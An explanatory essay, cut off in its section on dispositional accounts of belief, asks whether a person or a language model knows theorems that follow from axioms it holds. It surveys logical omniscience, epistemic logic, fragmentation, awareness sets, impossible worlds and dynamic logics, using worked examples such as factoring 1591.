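# What it takes for a learned system to know a derived logical truth

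## What is being asked when we ask whether a system knows a theorem?

A theorem is a statement that follows logically from a set of starting assumptions, called axioms. Someone can accept the axioms but never have thought of the theorem, or have no idea whether it is true. Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether such a person already knows the theorem in some sense, and about what changes when they work it out. The same questions now arise for language models, which can state axioms, answer mathematical questions and write proofs. They are harder to answer for language models because nobody can inspect one and list what it holds true.

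A small piece of arithmetic shows the difficulty. Someone who can multiply will probably say yes after a moment if asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps because they notice that the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. But most people will be stuck for a while if, without having seen that question, they are asked for the prime factors of 1591. They could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at 37, the twelfth prime.

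The example comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses it as a puzzle about knowledge. The same facts settle both answers, except that the second also requires 43 and 37 to be prime, which is easy to check. The puzzle is whether the person knew the factors all along. Stalnaker worries that whether someone can answer depends on how the question is worded, whereas what they know is supposed to be a fact about them even when nobody asks.

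### Logical truths, derivations and proofs

A logical truth is a statement that is true by logic alone. Suppose that if the train is late, Ana misses her connection; that if she misses her connection, she spends the night in Lyon; and that the train is late. Write *p* for "the train is late", *q* for "Ana misses her connection" and *r* for "Ana spends the night in Lyon". Then:

1. if *p* then *q* (premise)
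2. if *q* then *r* (premise)
3. *p* (premise)
4. *q* (from 1 and 3)
5. *r* (from 2 and 4)

This is a derivation, a sequence of steps that each follow by a rule and end in the statement derived. The only rule used here takes "if X then Y" and X, and gives Y. None of the three premises is a logical truth, and neither is the conclusion, since trains can be on time. But the single sentence that combines them, "if (if *p* then *q*) and (if *q* then *r*) and *p*, then *r*", is true whatever happens to Ana. For it to be false, *r* would have to be false while all three premises were true. If *r* is false, the second premise is true only if *q* is false. The first premise is then true only if *p* is false, which contradicts the third.

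This method applies to theorems generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logical Truth* states that, on almost every view, whenever a conclusion follows logically from finitely many premises, the conditional "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth. So a theorem T of axioms A yields the logical truth "if A, then T". Peano's axioms, the standard ones for the whole numbers, are infinite in number, but a derivation has finitely many steps and can use only finitely many of them, so only those go after the "if".

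The conditional matters because someone can be sure of the axioms A and still have no view about the theorem T, having failed to see that A implies T. Conversely, a student can know that a theorem follows from some odd set of geometrical axioms without believing those axioms. The student then knows the conditional, which is a logical truth, but doesn't thereby know the theorem.

The deductive closure of a set of statements contains those statements and everything that follows from them. The closure of Ana's three premises includes *q* and *r*, but also "*q* and *r*", "*r* or the moon is made of cheese", and infinitely many others. A statement can be in the closure even if no one has derived it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* counts a sentence as deducible from others when there is "an actual or possible deduction", and far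 more deductions are possible than anyone has carried out.

In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "if", "all" and "some", every valid argument has a derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes this result, which is called completeness. But no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of this logic, whether it is a logical truth, as the same encyclopedia's *Logical Truth* (2006) notes. Someone who has searched for a derivation for a long time and found none may therefore be unable to tell whether to keep searching.

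Mathematicians seldom write derivations in this strict sense. A textbook proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof includes every step, which makes it tedious to read but allows a program called a proof checker, such as the kernel of the Lean system, to verify each step against the rules.

### What knowing requires

Philosophers usually start from three conditions on knowing something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out. The statement must be true, so nobody can know that 84 is prime. The person must believe it. The belief must also have some support beyond being true, since someone who correctly calls a coin toss with no basis for the call didn't know how the coin would land.

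The third condition is usually called justification, but that word suggests that the believer has at some point produced an argument. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would not know how to justify it. "Warrant" is a better word, used here only as a label for whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. For example, the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and happen to find water there under a rock.

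Having good reasons for a belief is also different from holding the belief for those reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it basing, and Ingrid has based her belief on the cat. In a mathematical version, Ingrid has a sheet of paper in her desk with the multiplication 43 × 37 worked out on it, but she never reads it. When asked for two factors of 1591, she answers "37 and 43" because those are her lucky numbers.

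An occurrent belief is a thought that is in mind now, and a standing belief is one that a person keeps while asleep or busy with something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that only a little of what an adult believes can be at the front of the mind at once. When we say that someone knows a theorem, we nearly always mean the standing kind of belief, so a number theorist still knows that there are infinitely many primes while she is making lunch.

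Aaronson's example of two numbers suggests that identifying standing beliefs with stored ones is too simple. You have probably come across the fact that 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13), but it may take you a while to remember it. You can agree at once that 83190 is composite, though you have almost certainly never come across that fact. So the speed of an answer is a poor guide to whether it was stored.

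Explicit knowledge is what a system has concluded or stored and can use as it stands. Implicit knowledge is whatever follows from its explicit knowledge, whether or not anyone has worked it out. This use of "implicit" is much broader than one reported in the encyclopedia's entry on belief, on which a person implicitly believes only what they could swiftly derive. For example, someone who explicitly believes there are eight planets implicitly believes there are fewer than eleven. On the broader use, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic implicitly knows the factors of 1591 and of every other number. Counting all of this as knowledge in the full sense credits people with logical omniscience, and Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that someone who knows Peano's axioms should thereby know all their theorems.

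### Five situations that "knows the theorem" can describe

Ordinary speech uses "she knows it", or "it's in there somewhere", for at least five different situations.

1. The theorem follows from what the system holds. This is so for the person in the example before anyone has asked about 1591. It doesn't guarantee that they could derive the theorem, because the derivation may need more time or memory than they will ever have. When a number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, its factors follow from the same rules of arithmetic, and no known method lets a person or an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

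2. The system could derive it. Given paper and ten minutes, the person would get to 37 by trial division. But until they have done the search there may be no proof anywhere to point to, only a method that would lead to one.

3. A proof is available. The system stores a proof, or someone has given it one, or it can write one out on request without first having to hunt for it. This can happen with no understanding at all: a person can copy a proof out of a book, or recite it from memory, and not follow a line.

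4. The system has grasped the proof. It has followed the proof, so that it accepts the theorem because of it and sees how the steps support the conclusion. A year later the theorem may still fail to come to mind when it would be useful, especially if someone words the question in an unfamiliar way.

5. The system is aware of the theorem. It has the theorem in view now and can use it and report it.

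Someone can be in a later situation on the list without being in the earlier ones. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem and correctly report that mathematicians have proved it, but can't derive it or follow the proof. They are aware of the theorem without grasping it. Someone who is given a proof they could never have found has an available proof but lacks the ability to derive the theorem.

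"Aware" is also the most ambiguous word on the list. In the fifth situation it means access for use and report. In awareness logic, a branch of the logic of knowledge, the logician assigns each agent a set of sentences, and the agent explicitly knows only what is in that set. Elsewhere "aware" means knowing that one knows. The philosopher Colin Radford described a man called Albert who correctly answers a quiz question about the date of Queen Elizabeth's death (1603). Albert learned the date at school but is convinced that he is guessing. Radford thought that Albert knew the date and didn't believe it; others reply that he believed it tacitly, or that an answer given with so little confidence isn't knowledge. On any of these views, Albert can produce the date but doesn't take himself to know it. Finally, "aware" can refer to conscious experience, which none of the other senses obviously requires.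 Here that would be what it is like, if it is like anything, to see that a conclusion must be true.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes these probabilities with many multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do to a given input, and a large model has billions of them.

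Training sets the weights. Developers start with random numbers, run the network over an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. They then usually train the network further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

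This makes even the first of the five situations hard to apply. "What the system holds" sounds like a list of sentences, and training doesn't produce a list. Whether or not the equation 43 × 37 = 1591 appeared in the training text, the weights contain no register where one could look it up. Some philosophers think networks of this general kind do represent things, though in a form unlike sentences. Whether these representations amount to belief is also an open question. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories than older artificial systems did, if their representational capacities are complex enough.

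A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot take extra steps within a pass when a question is hard. A sampling procedure then turns the probabilities into text. It draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the input, and runs the network again. It can also take the likeliest token every time. When tokens are drawn at random, the same model can answer "37 and 43" on one attempt and something wrong on the next, so a single correct answer is weak evidence about what it knows.

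A model can do more computation when it writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before its answer, because every token of those steps becomes input to later passes. Asked for the factors of 1591, a model might write that 1591 is 1600 − 9, then that this is 40² − 3², and then that the factors are 37 and 43. If it has to give the first factor immediately, it must do all the work inside the network, which is called latent inference. So when we ask whether a model could derive a theorem, we need to specify how much it may write first.

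Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at every layer during a forward pass. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Researchers might collect activations while a model processes thousands of multiplication equations, half of them correct, train the probe to separate the correct from the incorrect, and test it on equations it has not seen. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about which equations are correct. They may carry this information even where the model's own written answers are wrong. However, a successful probe does not by itself show that the network uses the information.

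## Does knowing the axioms amount to knowing every theorem?

In the standard formal account of knowledge, anyone who knows the axioms knows every theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this account in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and most work in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, still builds on it. It starts from the idea that gaining knowledge means ruling out possibilities. Before you look out of the window, it may or may not be raining, for all you know. When you see the rain, you rule out the possibility that it isn't. Logicians call these possibilities possible worlds. A world is a complete and consistent way for things to be, as far as the matter under discussion goes. An agent knows a statement if and only if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open.

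### How omniscience follows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with a woman called Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. The hen in the yard clucks all the time, and the dog, when there is one, never barks. Write *p* for "there is a hen in the yard" and *q* for "there is a dog in the yard". There are four worlds:

| World | Hen (*p*) | Dog (*q*) |
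| --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

The actual world is w2. The clucking rules out w3 and w4, but the absence of barking rules out nothing, so w1 and w2 stay open. Both contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. Only one contains a dog, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

Each statement about the hen and the dog corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and four worlds form sixteen possible sets. Zoe knows the statements whose sets include both w1 and w2: "there is a hen", "there is a hen or a dog", "there is a hen or there is no dog", and the one that is true in all four worlds. Infinitely many sentences express each of these. For example, "there is a dog or there isn't" is true in all four worlds, and so is every other logical truth about hens and dogs. On this account, Zoe knows all of these truths, including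 those that would take a thousand pages to print.

Suppose a neighbour truthfully tells Zoe that if there is a hen in the yard, there is no dog. This rules out w1 and leaves only w2, where there is no dog. So she now knows that there is no dog, although the model includes no step where she infers it. Once she knows both premises, she knows the conclusion, because the premises together rule out every world where it is false.

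The same reasoning applies to any theorem T that follows from axioms A:

1. T follows from A, so "if A, then T" is a logical truth.
2. A logical truth is true in every possible world, so it is true in every world the agent's information leaves open.
3. So the agent knows "if A, then T".
4. The agent knows A, so A is also true in all the open worlds.
5. In any world where A and "if A, then T" are both true, T is true.
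6. So T is true in every open world, and the agent knows T.

Logicians call the move from 1 to 3 necessitation, and the move from 3 and 4 to 6 closure under known implication. Neither move depends on how long the derivation of T is, or on how much time or memory the agent has. Changing which worlds the agent can rule out does not block the move to 6, because closure holds in every model of this kind.

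People plainly don't know every theorem that follows from the axioms they know. In *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, Solaki (2017) describes a brilliant mathematician who knows the axioms of set theory but not all their consequences. She also points out that players often know the exact state of a game, from which a winning strategy follows mathematically, and still don't play that strategy; many games would be pointless if they did.

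### Can the result be defended?

Hintikka saw the problem but kept his rules. He replied that they describe which claims to knowledge and ignorance a person can defend together, rather than everyday knowledge. Suppose someone could show you, by an argument you would accept, that a statement follows from things you say you know. It would then be irrational to keep saying that you don't know whether the statement is true, and Hintikka called such a position indefensible.

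Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that this reading doesn't fit the logic in either direction. Almost anyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, so it would be indefensible to deny knowing it. But Hintikka's logic doesn't imply that anyone knows it, because it isn't a truth of logic. Conversely, the logic implies that people know some statements that no argument would get them to accept. These include sentences too long for any physical being to read and, for intuitionists, who reject some classical rules of proof, conclusions that only those rules yield.

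One could repair the definition by dropping the condition about what the person would accept and requiring only that a proof exist. But then Hintikka's only defence of the claim that we know whatever follows from what we know is that it follows, which nobody had disputed. Jago credits the philosopher Roderick Chisholm with noticing this circularity first. Chisholm also thought "indefensible" was an odd word. If Ana says truthfully that Ben knows the rules of arithmetic but not the factors of 1591, nothing is wrong with her statement. At most, one could fault Ben for not having worked them out, and that would be harsh if the number had six hundred digits.

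Another defence treats omniscience as a harmless simplification, like a physicist's frictionless plane. Sometimes it is harmless. Nobody who uses the model of Zoe's yard cares that it implies she knows some very long tautologies. But in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella list applications where the simplification removes the thing under study. Security researchers want to reason about attackers who can't factor a large number. Game theorists want to know what players will do when an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) is hard to compute.

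In 1991 Robert Stalnaker made the general objection that computation and information processing make no sense as activities of an agent who already knows every consequence of what she knows, since she would have nothing to compute. I think this objection is decisive for the question about theorems. Ignoring friction is reasonable when it has little effect on the motion, but the idealisation that an agent knows every consequence ignores the work of deriving a theorem, which is largely what separates having the theorem from having only its axioms.

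One can still use Hintikka's logic as a theory of implicit knowledge, for which omniscience holds by definition. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, accepts this use. One might use the theory to study what information an agent stores, or what the world would be like if everything the agent knows were true. But we would still lack a theory of explicit knowledge.

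### If there is only one necessary truth

Stalnaker, who raised the objection, also defends the possible-worlds account, on which the content of a belief is the set of worlds in which it is true. Necessary truths are true in every world, so they all have the same content. On this account, everyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 thereby knows that 43 × 37 = 1591. Stalnaker then has to explain what people lack when they can't say whether 1591 is prime. The thesis *In Defence of Logical Omniscience* describes his answer as two complementary theories, one about language and one about how people integrate separate dispositions to act.

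According to the theory about language, people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant of a fact about words. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives an everyday case that this theory explains well. Someone walking around in a T-shirt might say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means.

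Arithmetic is harder to treat this way. Someone who asks about 1591 usually knows what the digits and the multiplication sign mean. Together, these facts about words entail that the sentence "43 × 37 = 1591" is true. By closure, the person already knows that the sentence is true, so Stalnaker, who had explained away omniscience about numbers, still faces it for sentences about numbers.

Schwarz illustrates the same problem with an explanation he gave his ten-year-old daughter of why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b* when divided by 3. Schwarz reports that at no point could she have said "oh, I didn't know that", even about the notation. The explanation only helped her make explicit what she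 already knew. Parikh connects this kind of puzzle with Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates suggests that we learn nothing from deduction. Parikh finds that answer unsatisfying.

According to the theory of integration, which David Lewis also developed in 1982, a mind holds its information in several separate bodies, called fragments, and different fragments guide different actions. On this theory, to infer is to combine fragments. Suppose that Zoe has heard the clucking and what the neighbour said, but has never thought about the two together. One fragment leaves open w1 and w2. The other, which contains only "if there is a hen, there is no dog", leaves open w2, w3 and w4. Each fragment leaves open a world with a dog in it, so she doesn't know in either fragment that there is no dog. When she combines them, only w2 is left, and she knows that there is no dog.

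I find this a much more plausible description of what happens when someone misses an inference than the theory about language. But it still depends on that theory. Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, and logical truths are true in all possible worlds, so Zoe knows every logical truth in every fragment. And if one fragment contains all the axioms that a proof uses, it contains the theorem too. To explain why someone doesn't know the factors of 1591, Stalnaker has to say that different fragments contain different facts about notation, and that the calculation brings them together.

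Schwarz thinks that fragmentation, at least in the versions he knows, is still too crude. He describes a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew that the opponent could make a certain bishop move, knew which two replies would then be available, and could have seen that each led to mate. Such players can typically combine two or three such facts but not seven or eight. If the facts are all in one fragment, the player should have seen the mate, but if each is in its own fragment, it is unclear why combining two of them is so easy.

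Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience*, offer a version that partly addresses this. They represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of confidence), each of which governs the agent's choices under a particular condition. As the agent's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her, so she can reason her way to an unobvious conclusion. She can also decide rationally what to attend to next. But the account depends heavily on what counts as obvious, and someone has to specify which steps are obvious to which agent. Schwarz suspects that the facts about how an agent stores and retrieves information may have no simple general description.

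### Adding a filter

The other main strategy is to change the logic to separate explicit from implicit belief. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Hector Levesque and gives it a simple form. Each agent has a belief base, a set of sentences, and explicitly believes exactly the sentences in it. She implicitly believes a sentence if and only if it is true in every situation where the whole base is true and the assumptions shared by all the agents hold. If her base contains *p* but not *q*, and all the agents assume that *p* implies *q*, she believes *q* only implicitly.

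Levesque's approach to explicit belief preserves more logical inferences. It allows a sentence and its negation to have independent truth values, so both can be true in the same situation. "If *p* then *q*" amounts to "not *p*, or *q*", so it is true in a situation where *p* and "not *p*" are both true and *q* isn't. An agent can therefore believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without believing *q*. But she is still omniscient about a logic weaker than classical logic. As Rasmussen points out, an agent who knows two sentences also knows their conjunction, the conjunction of that with either of them, and so on without end.

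Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic works by filtering. They start from Hintikka's worlds and then give each agent, in each world, a set of sentences called the awareness set. The key clause is:

*The agent explicitly knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world her information leaves open and it is in her awareness set.*

The first half of this is Hintikka's definition, which now defines implicit knowledge. Suppose that Zoe's information leaves open only w2, and that her awareness set contains *p* and "if *p* then not *q*" but not the sentence "not *q*". Then she explicitly knows both premises, but knows only implicitly that there is no dog. If the logician adds "not *q*" to the set, Zoe explicitly knows it too.

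The model doesn't explain how that sentence got into the set, and this is its main weakness. If the set can contain any sentences, then Zoe might explicitly know "*p* and *q*" but not *p*, or might never know any consequence of what she knows. A natural condition to prevent this is that an agent who is aware of a sentence is also aware of the sentences that make it up. But "not *q*" is part of "if *p* then not *q*", so with this condition Zoe automatically knows that there is no dog, and someone who knows *p* and a chain of a thousand conditionals that starts from *p* automatically knows where the chain ends.

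Fagin and Halpern's motivation for the awareness set was that one can't know something without having a concept of it. The set is a list of sentences, which a logician could use to record which concepts a person has, which sentences a database contains or which sums a pocket calculator has finished. The name "awareness" can mislead, because an agent's having such a set implies nothing about whether she has any experience, or what it is like. A closely related approach, algorithmic knowledge, replaces the list with a procedure that computes what the agent knows.

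Some recent logics use a filter with a clearer rationale. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, point out that "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds but are about different things. They therefore take the content of a sentence to have two parts, the worlds where it is true and its topic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, apply topics to ignorance. On their definition, an agent is ignorant whether a statement is true if she doesn't grasp its topic, or if her information leaves open both a world where it is true and a world where it is false. (Grasping a topic means roughly having the concepts, which is much less than grasping a proof.)

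Their example, adapted from Stalnaker, is William III of England. He could think about whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear weapons, so they count him as ignorant of the tautology that either England can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't. They add that he was in no position to begin the reasoning that leads to this answer, which doesn't mean he would have been unable to work it out if someone had shown him the formula.

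This explains William's case well, but it doesn't help with someone who has all the concepts. A logical truth is not false in any world, so by the definition anyone who grasps its topic isn't ignorant of it. Zoe has the concepts of a hen and a dog, and under their logic she still counts as knowing every tautology about them. Most people who haven't factored 1591 have the concepts of a number, a product and a prime, but are missing a calculation.

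### Letting in impossible worlds

In 1975 Hintikka himself took a different approach. He noted that four claims can't all be true: (1) knowing something means that it is true in every world one's knowledge leaves open; (2) people fail to know some consequences of what they know; (3) logical truths are true in every possible world; and (4) every world one's knowledge leaves open is logically possible. He rejected the fourth, because people can't trace the consequences of what they know forever and so have to consider options that look possible but "contain hidden contradictions".

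Hintikka wanted these impossible worlds to be only subtly impossible. He used models in which one evaluates "all" and "some" by drawing individuals from an urn. The urn's contents stay the same in an ordinary world but may change between draws in an impossible one, say after the second draw. That change can't affect a sentence that needs only two successive draws, but it might affect one that needs three. Understanding a sentence that needs two draws gives someone no reason to consider a third, so they may miss a consequence that depends on it.

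This ingenious approach gives a definite measure of how deeply the contradiction is hidden, but it only helps with sentences that contain "all" or "some". The words "and", "or" and "not" involve no draws, so they behave classically in every urn model, and the agent still knows every tautology built from them.

In the more general version that Halpern and Pucella describe, an impossible world comes with a list of the sentences that are true in it, and the list can be anything. Since *p* and "if *p* then *q*" can be on the list without *q*, knowledge is no longer closed under implication. Schwarz doubts that such worlds describe anyone's mind. He asks which impossible situation the chess player had in view when overlooking the mate. Neither a situation where the bishop couldn't move nor one where moving it was no threat seems right, since the player knew about the bishop and knew what it threatened.

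Halpern and Pucella review a theorem showing that, in one setting, awareness sets and impossible worlds give much the same theory. For any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the awareness model, her information leaves open no worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all the open worlds and the awareness set alone determines what she knows. In the impossible-worlds model, she leaves open one world, an impossible one where exactly the listed sentences are true. With this much flexibility, no general principle about knowledge holds, not even that someone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p*.

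The equivalence fails if the agent has to leave open at least one logically possible world. Everything she believes must then be true in that world, so on either approach she can't believe a contradiction, even a well-hidden one. The two approaches also differ about beliefs about beliefs, in models where the actual world needn't be one of those she leaves open. With impossible worlds, an agent who believes that she believes *p* does believe *p*. With awareness sets she might not, because *p* could be in her awareness set in every world she leaves open but not in the actual one. Halpern and Pucella find that the approaches differ further when the models include probabilities.

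### Neither omniscient nor incompetent

It is easy, then, to build a logic where the agent isn't omniscient, but hard to do so while leaving her able to reason. Rasmussen sets two demands. The first is that what an agent with limited resources knows shouldn't be closed under any rule of logic, except the trivial one that she knows what she knows. She may know *p* and *q*, for example, without knowing a conjunction that repeats them hundreds of times. The second is that if she knows the premises of a valid inference and knows the rule, she can infer the conclusion given enough resources. Someone who knows that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, can surely work out that it is cold.

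Rasmussen, following Jens Christian Bjerring and Jago, explains why it doesn't work to say that people know the easy consequences of what they know but may miss the hard ones. In terms of impossible worlds, this compromise means that the agent considers only worlds that obey the easy rules. If the premises of a proof are true in some world and its conclusion is false, the proof must have a first line that isn't true there. That line follows by a single easy step from earlier lines, all of which are true, so the world breaks an easy rule.

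We can check this with Ana's missed connection. Her premises were *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*", and the conclusion was *r*. Suppose the premises are true in some world and *r* isn't. Then either *q* isn't true there and the step from *p* to *q* fails, or *q* is true and the step from *q* to *r* fails. The same reasoning works for a proof with a million steps, so a world that obeys all the easy rules obeys all the rules. The argument also applies to awareness sets closed under easy steps.

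Hawke and colleagues mention proposals that avoid this problem while keeping impossible worlds. These proposals rank the worlds by how blatant the impossibility is, so that an agent can rule out worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 but perhaps not worlds where Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Hawke and colleagues grant that this approach falls between the two extremes. Rasmussen faults all the logics above for describing only what an agent knows at one moment and leaving out the reasoning that takes her from one moment to the next.

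Dynamic logics put the reasoning in. Ho Ngoc Duc, in the 1990s, replaced closure under known implication with a weaker principle:

*If the agent knows p and knows "if p then q", then after some course of thought she may know q.*

Bjerring and Mattias Skipper later developed a version that specifies what an agent can believe after a given number of steps. Solaki's systems similarly break reasoning into applications of single rules, and one tracks the resources each step uses. In such logics, Ana can start out knowing only her three premises. After one step she knows that she misses her connection, and after two she knows that she spends the night in Lyon. This meets both of Rasmussen's demands, because she doesn't know any consequence until she has drawn it, but she is able to draw it.

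I think this is broadly right, but it leaves a lot out. Duc's "some course of thought" could take longer than the age of the universe. Counting the steps in a derivation gives a better measure, but it doesn't show how hard the derivation is to find, since a ten-line proof can take a century to discover.

Hawke and colleagues have two other complaints about solutions that divide knowledge into an explicit part with almost no logic and an implicit part with all of it. The first is that they are asking about knowledge as such, for any agent, however clever or limited. They agree that such an agent can know Peano's axioms without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, even if the axioms settle it. The second is that some closure principles hold without any reasoning. For example, they think nobody can know that Jones is horrendously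 late without knowing that Jones is late. If this required an inference, someone could know the first fact and not yet have inferred the second. They explain the connection by saying that the second fact is part of the content of the first.

This contradicts Rasmussen's first demand, taken literally. But his main example is of someone who fails to build a huge conjunction out of two simple facts, while Hawke and colleagues' example is of someone who takes a fact apart. One could accept both by allowing closure only from a fact to its parts. Whether we should depends on what it takes to know a conjunction. If a system stores the sentence "*p* and *q*" but gives no sensible answer when asked about *p*, Hawke and colleagues can say that it only stored the sentence and never knew the conjunction. That seems right to me, but it means that we can't determine what a system knows just from a list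 of the sentences it stores.

They propose three separate causes for the inferences that do fail. The first is topic. Someone can know that 113 guests attended a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime. The second is the fragmentation of knowledge. The third, which the other approaches mostly ignore, is that new knowledge can destroy old knowledge. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because her reliable tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2 because her professor, who is rarely wrong, mistakenly told her it was true. Beth then carefully proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. Theorem 1 and this inconsistency together entail that Theorem 2 is false. But she has no reason to trust the tutor over the professor, so she sensibly stops believing Theorem 1 and therefore no longer knows it.

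Beth made no mistake in her reasoning, and more time or memory wouldn't have helped her. What she knew implied that Theorem 2 was false, but drawing out the consequences didn't lead her to know that it was. So we shouldn't think of implicit knowledge as what an agent would know if she thought for long enough.

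## Must a belief be stored, or is being able to derive it enough?

Most philosophers think knowledge requires belief. If they are right, someone who doesn't believe a theorem doesn't know it, however firmly they believe the axioms. So whether a person can know a truth they have never worked out depends on what it takes to believe something.

Two truths about numbers make good test cases. One is Aaronson's example, that 83190 is composite. Ben, who knows ordinary arithmetic, has never thought about it but would agree at once. The other is that every positive whole number is the sum of at most nine cubes. For example, 23 needs all nine, two eights and seven ones. Arthur Wieferich published a proof in 1909, and Aubrey Kempner later repaired a gap in it. The theorem follows from axioms Ben accepts, but he has never heard of it and wouldn't know whether it is true.

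Ben's limited time is one reason to deny that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Another is that their beliefs can be inconsistent. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, retells an example from David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If Lewis had believed every consequence of his beliefs, he would have believed that 83190 is composite, that it is prime, and every other statement along with its denial. At most some consequences count as beliefs, and philosophers disagree about which.

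### Three accounts of belief

On the most common account, to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays the right role, which includes being available for reasoning and for deciding what to do. Philosophers sometimes picture this representation as a sentence in a "belief box". If only stored representations count, Ben believes neither of the two truths. But then he also doesn't believe that there are fewer than 5,000 planets unless he has stored that sentence, and nobody stores a separate sentence for each such number.

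Daniel Dennett's notion of implicit belief avoids this, because it also covers whatever someone could swiftly derive from a stored belief. Ben has stored the rule that even numbers above 2 are composite, and he can see that 83190 ends in 0, so he implicitly believes that it is composite. He can't swiftly derive the theorem about cubes, so he doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that swiftness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what Ben implicitly believes and what he could merely work out.

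A vague boundary isn't fatal, since baldness has one too. A bigger problem is that how swiftly Ben can derive something depends on things that seem unrelated to what he believes, such as whether he has a pencil, or whether someone asks him to check the factors of 1591 or to find them. Dennett's proposal also has to restrict the starting points to stored beliefs. If Ben could start from implicit beliefs too, a long enough chain of swift steps would take him to every theorem. But it isn't obvious why a belief must be stored to support another.

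What a system has to derive also depends on the format of its representations. Some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps than sentences. A map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets, and fewer than ten, without anyone inferring one from the other. Dennett described a harder case, a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early. The program doesn't contain the instruction "get the queen out early", and nothing it contains quickly yields that instruction. The pattern comes from how its many specific strategies work together. If we count that as an implicit belief, we are attributing it because of how the program behaves, not because of what it has stored or could derive.

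In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi made a different distinction, between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe. Someone with a dispositional belief already holds it and only needs to call it to mind, while someone with a disposition to believe hasn't yet formed the belief but would on considering the question. On this view Ben was merely disposed to believe that 83190 is composite. He wasn't even disposed to believe the theorem about cubes, except in the weak sense that a patient enough teacher could persuade him.

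Audi's distinction suits questions about derivation better than Dennett's, because it treats inferring as something that gives a person a new belief. It also fits the principle, accepted by many philosophers of mind, that reflecting on Q and "if Q then P" typically causes someone to believe P. If reflection causes the belief, the person presumably didn't have it before. But the distinction conflicts with what most of us would say about Ben, which is that he believed all along that there are fewer than 5,000 planets. It is also hard to apply. If someone says after a pause that 91 is composite, even they may not know whether they remembered it or worked it out.

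According to dispositional accounts, a believer's inner workings matter only because of what they lead the believer to do. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. People who believe this tend to say so when asked, offer beer to thirsty guests, feel surprised if they find the fridge empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. He calls such a cluster of tendencies a dispositional stereotype. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition in it is necessary or sufficient.

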